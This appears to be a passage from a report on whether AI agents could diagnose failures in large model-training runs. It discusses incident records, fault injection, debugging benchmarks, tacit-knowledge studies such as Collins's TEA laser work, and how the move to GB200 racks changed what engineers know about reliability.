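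This pattern has at least two explanations. Agents may be unable to diagnose failures on large runs, as the late view holds. Or companies may not have tried them there much, because the best agents are only months old, or may not have published the results, because details of flagship runs are secret. The research results make the second explanation more plausible than it was in early 2026, at least for software bugs. A model that solves most of the bugs that took OpenAI's researchers hours to days should be able to solve some of those that stop a large run. There is almost no evidence on whether AI can diagnose intermittent hardware faults or slow drifts in the loss.

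A company could learn much more by replaying old incidents from its own large runs. It would give an agent only the logs and code available when each alarm went off, then add new evidence in the order the engineers obtained it. The test would include alarms that turned out to be harmless, and the company would score the agent on how soon it named the right cause and how often it blamed something that was working properly. The agent still couldn't try a fix and watch the result, but it would face the same uncertainty as the people on call. The obstacle is a shortage of cases. At the rate seen in Meta's Llama 3 run, a company that trained at that scale all year would collect only about 20 incidents that needed significant manual work.

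## Whether synthetic faults can replace private incident records

Companies could make up for the shortage of real incidents by causing failures on purpose, which engineers call fault injection. An engineer who slows down one chip in a test job knows the right diagnosis in advance, so a program can grade an agent's answer. Diagnosis would then have the verifiable reward it usually lacks, and the company could produce as many examples as it can pay for. Whether this works depends on how closely injected faults resemble real ones, and on how much agents need examples at all.

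### What outsiders can read

The fullest public records of large runs are several years old. Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 GPUs between November 2021 and January 2022, then published its on-call engineers' logbook. The logbook is 114 pages long, according to notes by Lockwood, who calculates that the job made progress only 52–59% of the time. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts and more than 100 replaced machines.

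The paper is most informative about cases where the loss shot up and stayed up. Engineers usually rescued the run by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the parameters. The paper also lists remedies that didn't work, such as a simpler optimizer that soon stopped making progress, so the team switched back. It reports only which measurements tended to go wrong together when the loss rose, and doesn't confirm a cause. For hardware failures, it counts the machines that engineers removed but doesn't list what was wrong with them.

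BigScience, an open research collaboration, trained BLOOM on 384 GPUs in 2022. It kept a public chronicle and copied the run's main log to a public site every hour, so outsiders got measurements as well as a narrative. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* reports one or two GPU failures a week and several stoppages of 5 to 10 hours. Some hangs appeared only when the team used all 48 machines.

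*Deadlock workaround* (stas00, 2022) describes a hang that recurred while the team was measuring BLOOM's validation loss. This time a tool had recorded what every process was doing, and a colleague of stas00 traced the hang to a race condition in PyTorch's data loader that PyTorch's developers had supposedly fixed. The post gives the symptom, the cause and the workaround, but links to Hugging Face's internal chat for the full discussion. Any explanations the team considered and rejected are probably in that chat, and an agent would need them to learn how to search for a cause.

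Few projects have been as open since. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), a list of public training logbooks, includes six projects, none later than 2023. More recent material tends to be advice. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) teaches lessons from real runs on its supercomputers. MaxText's *Troubleshooting*, a guide to Google's open-source training software, lists known causes of hangs. In it, Google asks users to send a copy of the compiled program in some cases that need more debugging, so what it learns from those cases may never become public.

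Detailed accounts of failures at the leading AI companies are rarer still. The best-known is Anthropic's from September 2025, which concerns serving Claude to users rather than training it. InfoQ (2025) reports that three bugs overlapped: a routing error that affected 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour, a server misconfiguration that corrupted output, and an old compiler bug. Each bug had different symptoms on different hardware, so users' complaints did not point to any one cause. Anthropic never reproduced the compiler bug on Claude Sonnet 4 but undid the related change there anyway, so the cause is unconfirmed for that model. The company says it doesn't usually share this much detail about its infrastructure (quoted in Willison, 2025).

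### What companies have in their own records

The companies themselves have far more data. Salpekar and colleagues give a rate of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, so a company that trained at that scale all year would record about 29,000 interruptions. It would still lack a large number of different causes with reliable labels.

Meta's table of 678 interruptions has 16 classes, and several of them name a symptom rather than a cause. For instance, 61 interruptions are timeouts in the software that connects GPUs. Wang explains that such a timeout can come from a stalled processor, a hung kernel, mismatched instructions or a network fault, and that the machine reporting it may be healthy. Another 38 interruptions are labelled "system reboot", 39 are operating-system faults that hardware or software could have caused, and 7 are unknown. An agent can't tell from the label what went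 wrong in about a fifth of the incidents.

Many incidents also repeat the same fault. Meta's 37 cases of numerical errors came from seven machines, so an agent that trained on every case would see at most a handful of different defects.

A statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next incident will be of a kind nobody has seen before:

chance of a new kind = kinds seen exactly once ÷ incidents seen

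Only one of Meta's 16 classes contains exactly one incident, which gives a 1 in 678 chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. Another class, "software bug", contains 48 incidents. If those were 48 different bugs, then 49 kinds of failure occurred exactly once, and the chance rises to 49 in 678, or about 7%. A company with coarse labels could therefore conclude that it had seen almost every kind of failure, even though about one in 14 future incidents would be of a new kind.

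Good recovery software can make the labels worse. After ByteDance's software ended a hang by removing six machines, Wan and colleagues needed several days of testing to learn which ones were defective, and a company has little reason to do that after every incident. Even when engineers do look for the cause, finding it can take a long time. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 428 training failures on another company's platform, where engineers needed an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose a failure that users had escalated.

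An agent may learn little from an incident record even when the root cause is labeled correctly. OpenRCA, a public set of incidents for testing diagnosis, gives the root cause of each one but not which abnormal readings were relevant. An agent that gets the answer wrong may have overlooked the evidence, or the logs may never have contained it. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) tries to tell these cases apart by giving a second agent the right answer and having it look for a path from the evidence to it. If no such path exists, more training on the same records won't help.

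### Ways to make a fault

Engineers have several ways to create failures, and each suits some real failures better than others.

| Method | Real failures it resembles | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or freeze a process | Crashes and hangs | The reason the process stopped |
| Slow down a chip or a network link | Overheated chips, congested networks | Small slowdowns that come and go |
| Change numbers during a calculation | Silent data corruption | Defects that depend on heat, load or unusual inputs |
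| Add a bug to code, settings or data | Programming and configuration mistakes | Bugs that nobody thinks of adding |
| Replay or rewrite an old incident | That incident and close variants | What would have happened if someone had acted differently |

Injected faults are often easier to find than real ones. In one test of SCOUT, Wang delayed part of one GPU's work by 250 milliseconds, while replays without a fault stayed below 1.6 milliseconds. By contrast, ByteDance's slow machines were at most about 10% slower than the rest. Wang cautions that his tests show that the mechanism works but don't measure what share of physical failures it would catch. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) uses a more realistic method, cutting a GPU's power limit from 300 to 150 watts so that the chip actually slows down.

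Researchers imitate silent data corruption at several levels of detail. *TrainSDC* (2026) changes the outputs of a model's main components during training. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) starts closer to the hardware by working out what errors a defective circuit would produce, then reproduces them in a training run, including errors that come and go with heat and electrical stress. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) trained models no larger than 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU, so it doesn't cover how errors spread between machines.

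Large companies have a better option, because they own defective chips. A company could keep the faulty GPUs it removes from its runs and install one in a test cluster without telling the agent which GPU it is. The defect would be real, including the way it depends on heat and load, and the company would still know the right answer. Outsiders could do this only if someone gave or sold them the chips.

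Software bugs are the easiest faults to make in large numbers. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) injects 21 types of fault into 83 data systems, such as a company's sales database. In its main example, a table of exchange rates is one day out of date, so a dashboard shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, and no program reports an error. After each injection, the software runs the system, records the symptom and works out which tables lie between the fault and the dashboard, so it can check whether an agent looked at the relevant tables or just guessed. Seven commercial models found the right cause 48% of the time on average, but for a typical model, 18% of the correct answers lacked sufficient evidence.

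*Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of coding agents, reports that injected bugs take little effort to create because one working environment can be reused for many of them, but that they differ more from the problems users report. Recent projects therefore mix injected and real bugs.

Old incidents can also supply material. *SLS-Bench* (2026) turns 90 public incident reports into artificial logs for agents to summarise. But a report describes what its author eventually thought was important, so logs based on it probably contain fewer convincing false leads than the original logs did. Agents also can't try a fix on a log. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by running real open-source applications under load, breaking them and letting the agent repair them, but it has only 20 tasks, which people built by hand.

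### What injected faults leave out

An agent that trains on injected faults may learn to recognise the injection. In some scenarios of ITBench, a test of how well agents handle incidents, the tool that causes the failure is visible in the evidence, and the correct answer is to name that tool. No such tool exists in a real incident. *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents* (2026) describes a fairer version, in which the tool is hidden and the agent has to name the service that the tool affected. The paper's system found the right service in 8 of 12 scenarios.

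Researchers also tend to inject one fault at a time. *Beyond Microservices* does this to make clear which fault caused which symptom, and *LLM-PRISM* does it because overlapping hardware defects are rare. But some incidents are hard partly because faults overlap. Two bugs caused Rockset's crashes, and three caused the complaints about Claude. Testing combinations is feasible, at least for software, since Kwok and colleagues' 21 types of fault make only 210 pairs and 1,330 sets of three.

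Synthetic faults can also distort how often each fault occurs. GPU memory caused 23% of the interruptions in Meta's table and the cooling system 0.3%. If a company injected all 16 classes of fault equally often, its agent would see cooling failures about 20 times as often as they really occur, and might diagnose them too readily. The company needs real records to get the frequencies right, but a table of counts like the one Meta published is enough.

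The hardest failures to inject are those that nobody has imagined, and people who hold the late view can cite the bug in PyTorch's sum function found during GPT-4.5's training. A language model could still reach that function sooner or later by adding subtle memory errors to thousands of PyTorch functions at random. A program could then keep only the bugs that cause a repeatable symptom. Kwok and colleagues already use one model to propose faults that another model finds difficult, and a program to reject those that can't be reproduced.

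Injecting random bugs helps less with failures that occur only under a particular combination of code, hardware and scale. BLOOM's team encountered hangs that did not occur on fewer than 48 machines, and a company can't afford to run thousands of random experiments at the size of a flagship run. Injection is therefore most likely to replace private records for software bugs that a small test can reproduce, and least likely for faults that appear only when a very large cluster runs for weeks.

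### From injected faults to real ones

The direct test would be to train an agent on injected faults in large runs and then measure how well it diagnoses real ones. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Most of the related work of 2025 and 2026 concerns ordinary online services, and much of it makes no comparison with real incidents. *SLS-Bench* leaves that comparison to future work. So does *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), which analyses 5,000 attempts by agents to diagnose faults in test systems. *SREGym* (2026) offers live systems with injected faults and names reinforcement learning as its next step. Salpekar and colleagues likewise tested their hang-locating tool on hangs they had caused.

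*DataTrace* includes both injected faults and real incidents, so the two can be compared. Kwok and colleagues collected the real incidents from public code repositories, keeping those where the old code reproduced the problem and the repaired code did not. If models ranked in the same order on both sets, a company could reasonably use injected faults to choose between agents. The matching ranking would be weaker evidence about training, because every model could do worse on real incidents without changing the order.

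Kwok and colleagues also trained a model on injected faults. On similar tasks it had not seen, its accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%, and the share of its correct answers with enough evidence behind them rose from 83.7% to 94.6%. The model therefore gave correct answers with enough evidence in 35% of cases, up from 24%. The training evidently taught it to investigate more carefully, which should also help with real incidents. But the test used more injected faults of the same sort, so it can't show whether the improvement carries over to real ones.

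*Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) tests a different kind of transfer. It trained a small model on one system's faults and tried it on four other systems without further training. On one of the four, the model named the faulty component in 70% of incidents. The components had different names in each system, but the problems were of the same sorts, such as overloaded processors and network faults. This is good evidence that an agent can apply what it has learned to a new cluster. The late view also predicts this result, because on that view agents will do well on familiar failures wherever they occur.

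### Whether general debugging skill is enough

People who expect early automation can argue that agents don't need many examples of failed training runs, real or injected. Good engineers diagnose failures they have never seen by reading the code, forming a hypothesis and finding a quick test that could disprove it. A model that has learned to do this on ordinary software should be able to do it on a training run.

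Amazon's Plumbline is the best evidence for this argument. Its coding agent looks for faults in training software before teams use it on a new model, and traces the cause of any run or check that fails. The agent relies mainly on the code, the failed job's records, and small tests with trusted reference results, rather than a library of old incidents. In September and October 2026, it found 61 problems with three training frameworks and five models. Of these, 32 would have let the run continue with no error message. The agent traced 50 of the 61 to the code responsible.

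In one case, the software swapped the rows and columns of some matrices when loading a model called gpt-oss-20b. The matrices were square, so they still fitted and nothing crashed. Training began with a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell, and the run passed the checks for stable training. The agent noticed the mistake by reading the code, and a comparison with the model's original implementation confirmed it.

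The agent also showed that a failure in a large job can sometimes be reproduced with a small test. A job on eight machines had run out of memory, and the agent reproduced the error on one machine in about three minutes. It then found an operation in the code whose memory use grew rapidly with the length of the text. A formula based on that operation matched all 16 failed memory requests exactly.

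Still, these results fall short of a flagship run. The largest jobs used 16 machines with eight GPUs each, and the problems were mostly in software. People designed the checks and confirmed every finding. The agent may also have had help from records. Wen and colleagues were the first to raise only 8 of the 42 problems that developers have fixed or that have public reports, so an agent that could search public bug reports might have found some of the answers there. Plumbline also keeps a kind of record, because with each diagnosis it proposes a new check to catch the same problem next time.

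*Ekka* (2026) reports similar success with software that serves language models. Its agent diagnosed 17 known errors that had produced wrong results without a crash, at about $30 each. It then diagnosed four new errors, which the developers confirmed, and it could not have been trained on reports of those four.

Other results are less favourable. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested leading agents on 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run on many machines at once. It found substantial gaps between what the agents could do and what real debugging requires, and tunnel vision was a recurring weakness. Tunnel vision would be a serious fault in a case like GPT-4.5's, where the explanations that seemed most likely were all wrong. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of 705 failures reported by users of open models, adds that new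 kinds of failure are often missing from language models' training data.

The evidence so far suggests that general skill helps a lot with software faults when the agent can run small tests. OpenAI's test on its own research bugs also supports this. Incident records may matter more for hardware faults, where knowing how earlier chips failed could save days of testing.

A company could measure the value of its records by comparing three versions of the same model: one trained on its real incidents, one trained on injected faults, and one trained on neither. All three would diagnose later incidents with the same logs, code and freedom to run tests. If the version trained on neither did as well as the one trained on real incidents, private records would matter little. If only the version trained on injected faults did as well, outsiders could make up for the records they lack. The company would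 need to score familiar and new kinds of failure separately, because records might help only with the familiar ones.

Such a test would need more hard cases than one company is likely to have. To distinguish an agent that succeeds 50% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time, both would have to attempt roughly 50 to 90 incidents, depending on how often they fail on the same ones. A company with about 20 hard incidents a year would need at least two and a half years to collect that many, and by then it might be using different chips. Several companies could collect enough sooner by pooling their incidents, but they would have to share records they now keep private.

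## Whether the engineers' knowledge can be written down

Incident records contain only what somebody thought to record. An engineer who has worked on several large runs may know which alarms to ignore and which measurements to double-check without having written this down. Philosophers and sociologists call such skill tacit knowledge. The late view's claim about unwritten skill depends on how much diagnosis relies on tacit knowledge and whether records can convey it.

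The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, who argued in the 1960s that we know more than we can tell. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, can't explain how they keep their balance. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The words in brackets matter for automation because a company can collect knowledge that nobody has got round to stating, but knowledge that can't be stated would be a lasting obstacle to any method that relies on documents.

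### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, separates these possibilities by dividing tacit knowledge into three kinds.

Relational knowledge is what people could state but haven't, for example because they are keeping it secret or don't realise that someone else needs to be told. Collins calls it tacit "for no deep reason".

Somatic knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks someone could describe it in principle, even if the rider can't.

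Collective knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. In Collins's example of a master baker, a machine can do much of the baker's work but can't judge how much imperfection is acceptable in a loaf, because that standard is social. He sees no way to make such knowledge explicit by building gradually on what we know now, though he allows that a scientific breakthrough might make it possible.

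Most skilled work involves all three kinds, and newcomers learn all of them by spending time with people who have them. So even if new engineers learn best by sitting next to experienced ones, that doesn't show that the knowledge can't be written down.

### Building a laser from papers

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser. It was fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He found nobody who had built one from written sources alone, although there was a considerable literature and several people had tried. The laboratories learned through visits, phone calls and staff who moved between them.

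Much of what the papers lacked was relational knowledge. Some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, because they saw the visitors as competitors. Other details seemed too obvious to mention. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes a large, heavy capacitor that had to sit close to one of the laser's electrodes. A circuit diagram shows what the capacitor connects to but not where to put it, so people who worked only from the diagram stood it on the bench. This made the connecting wire too long for the laser to work, a problem that one more sentence in the instructions would have solved.

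Laboratories also passed on requirements that didn't matter. One supplied equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to follow them very precisely. A laboratory that tried found the machining impossibly difficult. Two others built working lasers, one using electrodes filed roughly to shape and the other using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

The study is weaker evidence for the late view than it may seem. Collins says scientists wrote the early papers mainly to establish that they had been first, whereas engineers write internal records to help their colleagues. Software is also much easier to copy than a laser. A laser builder had to know which features of a working device to reproduce, but an engineer can copy every line of training code and every setting, including those that nobody has recognised as important. Copying still doesn't reveal which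 settings are like the banister rail and could safely change. An agent could find out whether a setting matters by running small experiments, if its effect also appears on a few chips. Otherwise, the agent would need someone's experience or an expensive trial.

Some skills take much longer to spread. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of sapphire's quality factor, which indicates how slowly vibrations in the crystal die away. Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat the measurements, and Collins attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge.

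### Copying the bomb

Nuclear weapons are a harder test of what documents can convey, because some countries had unusually good documents and strong incentives to use them. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) includes a study, written with Spinardi, that describes two attempts to copy an American plutonium bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the bomb in 1945. Soviet scientists still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain had help from scientists who had worked on the original, but took five years and ended up with a different design. Many of the problems were practical, such as casting explosives in exact shapes.

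Mackenzie and Spinardi conclude in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the world could partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. If the designers died without training successors, the physics would survive in textbooks, but later generations would have to recreate the practical skills through a process much like the original invention.

The time these countries took depended on more than tacit knowledge. Both had to produce plutonium as well as design a bomb, and Britain put fewer resources into that than the United States had. MacKenzie also admits that other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, which counts against the idea that designers can learn only from people who have already built a bomb. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how, in the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no experience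 of nuclear weapons to design one from public information. They produced a credible design, although nobody built it.

The study's interviews with American weapons designers are more relevant to large training runs. The designers had decades of test results and simulation programs of up to a million lines, but they told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they still needed judgement to know which predictions to trust. One had tried to put everything into a secret textbook and failed because the knowledge was "too dynamic". Even a recruit who knew the relevant physics took five years to become useful.

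Many of these designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress the value of the experience they gained from testing. MacKenzie acknowledges this, but says the minority who supported a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge either. For AI, the difference in how often engineers get feedback is more important. Weapons designers learned from a limited number of very expensive explosions, while a large training run produces new measurements every few seconds. An agent therefore has much more to learn from, at least about how a run normally behaves.

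### Technicians who told stories

Of the classic studies, Julian Orr's covers the work most like diagnosing problems in large training runs. Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox, studied the technicians who repaired its photocopiers in the 1980s. Brand recounts in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* that the company's manuals led technicians through fixed sequences of tests, which didn't help with faults Xerox had not foreseen. Technicians solved the most baffling problems by talking to each other, often over meals, and passed on the solutions as stories.

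One story was about an improved circuit board. A short circuit in a certain part destroyed the old board. The new board survived, but the machine stopped and displayed an error code with many possible causes. The instructions for that code were to replace other parts, and they never mentioned the faulty one. The man telling the story had spent four hours on the problem with a colleague. They found that if they let the machine fail enough times, a second code occasionally appeared, and its instructions led to the fault. Anyone who had heard the story knew to wait for the second code.

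Xerox eventually got many of these stories into writing. In 1991, its researchers showed technicians a diagnostic AI system that they had spent years building. The technicians replied that it covered only common faults, which they could already fix. The researchers then built Eureka, a database of tips that the technicians wrote and checked themselves. Each tip stated a problem, its cause and its solution. In a two-month trial in France, 40 technicians with Eureka spent about 10% less on parts and 10% less time on repairs than 40 without it. These averages include routine repairs, so it's unclear how much Eureka helped with the hardest faults. But they show that much of what technicians had been telling each other was relational knowledge, which they could write down once they had a reason to.

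Eureka was less good at capturing what technicians knew about people. Brand says that it lost most of what the teams had learned about dealing with their customers. According to KMWorld's *Revisting the Knowledge Company of the Year*, technicians usually looked for the names and phone numbers of colleagues who had solved the problem before, rather than for technical clues.

### What training engineers know

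Nobody seems to have followed training engineers at work as Orr followed the technicians, so any account of the engineers' tacit knowledge is partly guesswork. Dividing that knowledge into Collins's three kinds still helps to show what an AI system could learn, and from where.

Relational knowledge is probably the largest part. Suppose an alarm about network errors goes off whenever a certain group of machines restarts. Nobody has written down that it means nothing, because everyone on the team already knows. But the company's systems have recorded each alarm, what the engineers did next and how the run behaved afterwards. If the alarm has gone off 200 times and engineers responded only 6 times, an agent can look for what was different about those 6. It might find that a second measurement had changed each time, and so learn when to ignore the alarm without anyone stating the rule.

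Logs are less helpful about reasons, because engineers often leave out the explanations they rejected, as in the public account of BLOOM's hang. These details may seem too obvious to mention, as with the capacitor. An agent could get many of them by asking a few questions after each incident, while the engineer still remembers. This would work well for relational knowledge, which Collins says people can make explicit at least a bit at a time.

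Physical skill matters mainly for hands-on work in the data centre, such as seating a cable or handling a delicate connector. Robots may take a long time to learn this work, but the people who diagnose faults in a run mostly work at a computer.

Collective knowledge is the hardest to capture. It includes how strange a loss curve can look before the lab would go back to an earlier checkpoint, and how much speed the lab would give up to avoid a small risk to the model. MacKenzie describes a similar problem in weapons production. Factories regularly found small nicks and scratches on parts. Discarding or fully testing every damaged part would have cost too much, so the factories reported the defects to the designers, who decided which ones mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at one laboratory handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon.

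An agent could learn a lab's standards from many decisions like these, as long as the standards stayed the same. But a lab racing a competitor may accept a flaw it would have rejected a month earlier, and the old decisions would then mislead the agent. The agent could ask the person in charge what the lab would accept. That would work well, but the person would still be making the decision, so the level of automation would be closer to 4 than to 5 on Epoch AI's scale.

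Knowing which people and tools to trust is easier to record than it sounds. Part of this knowledge is a track record, and an agent could calculate how often each engineer's or monitoring tool's past warnings proved right. Another part is social, such as knowing that a normally cautious colleague who says "probably fine" is worried.

### Learning without explicit rules

People who expect early automation have a more basic objection, that AI no longer needs anyone to state the rules. Polanyi's claim was a serious problem for programmers who had to put every step into words, but a language model learns from examples instead, as people often do.

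In 1974, Collins argued that some of the rules for using the symbol x in algebra may be impossible to formulate. A student has to know that x means the same thing in chalk as in ink, that it can stand for different numbers in different problems, and that a capital X is sometimes a different symbol and sometimes not. Any list of such rules grows until it resembles a list of every past use of x, and it still doesn't cover new cases. Language models now use x correctly without having been given such a list. Collins also compared acquiring tacit knowledge to learning a language, and that comparison was once a reason to think machines couldn't do it.

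The AI system that disappointed Xerox's technicians was an old-style expert system, so its failure is weak evidence about models that learn from examples. An agent inside a lab can also read the same messages, code and dashboards as the engineers, including those from before it arrived. A new engineer would need years to absorb a fraction of this material.

But models learned to use x from a huge number of examples. A lab might decide whether to roll back a flagship run only a few dozen times a year, and often for reasons that appear nowhere in the data. A model can learn from examples without explicit rules, but only if the examples contain the information that engineers used.

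### What engineers only say aloud

The best reply in defense of the late view is that much of this information is never written down. Engineers in the same room can suggest causes, argue about them and reject most of them without recording any of it. Orr found that technicians solved most of the hard cases he observed by reinterpreting facts they already had, which is why they liked to work through such cases with a colleague. A record of the facts and the final answer would omit the reinterpretation that solved the problem. The votes on the GPT-4.5 bug are public only because OpenAI's staff later talked about them on camera.

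A company could record its engineers' conversations and transcribe them with software, but the engineers might then say less. When Xerox gave some of its technicians two-way radios, they insisted that managers not listen in. Another Xerox technician kept the tips he actually used on a separate sheet instead of writing them in his manual, in case inspectors thought he was departing from official procedure. Engineers on a training run might be similarly reluctant to say on a recording that they don't understand a fault or don't trust another team's figures. Those remarks are among the most useful for an agent to hear.

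Working with agents may itself reduce the problem, because people have to express their questions and objections in words that a computer can store. When one of OpenAI's teams stopped holding office hours, some of the questions colleagues used to ask in person presumably went to agents and left a transcript. The hardest discussions may be the last to move to agents, since engineers will keep having them with each other as long as they trust each other's judgement more than an agent's.

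### Repeating an old run

If a team's knowledge ends up in its code and records, a much smaller team should be able to repeat its work. Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pre-training, estimated in OpenAI's recorded discussion of the run that five to ten people could probably retrain GPT-4 from scratch with what the company then knew. Altman said GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds.

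The estimate suggests that OpenAI had turned a lot of its engineers' skill into software within about two years. It doesn't show that the software was enough by itself, because the five to ten people would presumably be experienced OpenAI staff. Similarly, people who had already built a TEA laser could build another quickly, while those who had only the papers failed. A more informative test would be to give the same code and records to capable engineers who had never worked on a large run, or to an AI agent, and see whether they could complete the run without consulting anyone who had.

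Repeating GPT-4 would also be easier than training its successor. *GPT-4.5* quotes Tootoonchian as saying that OpenAI could not have trained the newer model on exactly the same software and hardware stack. The company had to change how the system managed the run's state, so some of what its engineers had learned from GPT-4, written down or not, applied to a system they no longer used.

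## How new chips change the value of experience

OpenAI's software changes between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 made some of its experience obsolete. A new generation of chips does the same to every company that adopts it. The links between chips also change, as do the cooling, the drivers (the software that lets programs use a chip) and the formats in which chips store numbers. The number of chips that fail together can change too. Engineers then have to relearn which faults to expect, and so does any AI system that learned from the old machines' records.

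### From eight-GPU servers to 72-GPU racks

NVIDIA's move from H100 servers to GB200 racks changed all of these at once. In both systems, a fast connection called NVLink joins a group of GPUs closely enough for them to share the arithmetic of a single layer, and this group grew from 8 GPUs to 72. The table draws on NVIDIA and on *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

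| | H100 server | GB200 rack |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs joined by NVLink | 8 | 72 |
| Cooling | Air | Liquid |
| Power per GPU | 700 W | 1,200 W |
| Smallest number format | 8 bits | 4 bits |
| Price for a very large buyer | About $190,000 | About $3.1 million |

Larger NVLink groups help because chips in different groups have to communicate over a much slower network. SkyPilot's *Grace Blackwell needs a new scheduler* (2026), a post by a company that sells scheduling software, cites a test in which splitting layers across the slower network cut training throughput by 43%. Engineers using H100 servers therefore learned to split each layer across at most eight chips. On a GB200 rack, where NVLink connects many more chips, keeping to eight wastes most of the benefit of the larger group.

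On Meta's racks, a single broken GPU could also interrupt training across the whole group of 72, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026). Meta now trains on 64 GPUs in each group and keeps the other eight as spares. Reflection's choice to use 16 of the 18 servers in each rack for Beam also gives 64 GPUs, since each server holds four.

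An older rule about spares no longer holds with the new chips. ByteDance needed only four spare machines for a job on 1,024, or 0.4%, because any spare could replace any broken machine. On the new chips, a spare GPU in another rack can't join a group that depends on NVLink, so each rack needs its own spares, and the reserve rises to 11%. An engineer who planned for 0.4% would leave most racks without a spare.

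The wiring adds another problem. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* describes the GB300, a newer version of the rack, in which every GPU has a link to each of 18 switch chips.<br>

By that 2026 paper's figures, a rack of 72 GPUs with 18 links each has 1,296 links, while an eight-GPU server with 18 links per GPU has 144. A bad link in the rack can disturb nine times as many GPUs as one in the server.

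Experience doesn't always transfer even within one generation of chips. NVIDIA's B300 chip comes in both eight-GPU servers and 72-GPU racks, and *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) warns that measurements on the two are not directly comparable.

### Reliability in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that nobody had yet done a large training run on GB200 racks. The copper backplane, which carries NVLink through the rack, was unreliable even after long testing, and the tools for diagnosing its faults were still underdeveloped.

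Meta had similar trouble at Prometheus, its cluster in Ohio. ServerNews reports that the cluster at first had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs, or one per GPU every eight days, compared with about one every six years in the Llama 3 run. With more than 600,000 connections, a slight loss of signal quality was enough to make links repeatedly drop out and recover. Meta began monitoring the links continuously and stress-tested racks before putting them into service. A year later the count was down to about 11 a day.

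*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's own figures for training its Muse Wonder models. The runs had one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours, and later changes, including firmware fixes, raised the interval to more than 54,000 GPU-hours. Eleven interruptions a day would mean one per 17,500 GPU-hours, so the two sets of figures presumably measure different things.

By Meta's own figures, its new racks in 2026 were about as reliable per GPU as its H100s had been during the Llama 3 run, with roughly one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours. Meta had already done better on older machines. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in the 32,000-GPU job, or one per 83,000 GPU-hours if each server held eight GPUs. Reliability fell with the new racks, and Meta needed at least a year of work to recover part of the loss.

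Recovery software carried over better. In Beam's reinforcement learning, which used about 10,500 GB300 GPUs, it resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures.

### What expires and what lasts

Knowledge of a particular product loses its value fastest. NVIDIA's GPUs report faults as numbered XID codes, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that faults in NVLink's switches appeared as XID 149. Knowing this doesn't help with a chip that uses different codes. Reflection also found that a bug in version 2.27 of NCCL, NVIDIA's software for exchanging data between GPUs, hid network-card failures. Once a company moves to a version without the bug, suspecting it wastes an engineer's time.

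Tuned kernels also lose value when new chips arrive. In a test on 128 H100s, Patel and Nishball found that better NVIDIA software raised MFU from 34% to 54% during 2024. Much of the gain came from kernels and communication routines written for that hardware, and engineers have to redo a lot of such work for a new chip.

An engineer's sense of which faults are common can also mislead them on a different cluster. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that memory errors are 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on the H100 as on the older A100. NVLink errors were the largest group of faults on the Korean cluster that Lablup studied, at 29.4%, while memory errors were the largest group in ByteDance's clusters, at 38.9%. The comparison is rough because Lablup counted only faults with an XID code. Still, an engineer who moved from ByteDance to the Korean cluster and kept checking memory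 first would often start with the wrong component.

Methods that don't depend on the chip stay useful much longer. Engineers can compare a machine with any chip to its peers, as ByteDance's recovery software does, or to its own readings from the last time it ran the same job.

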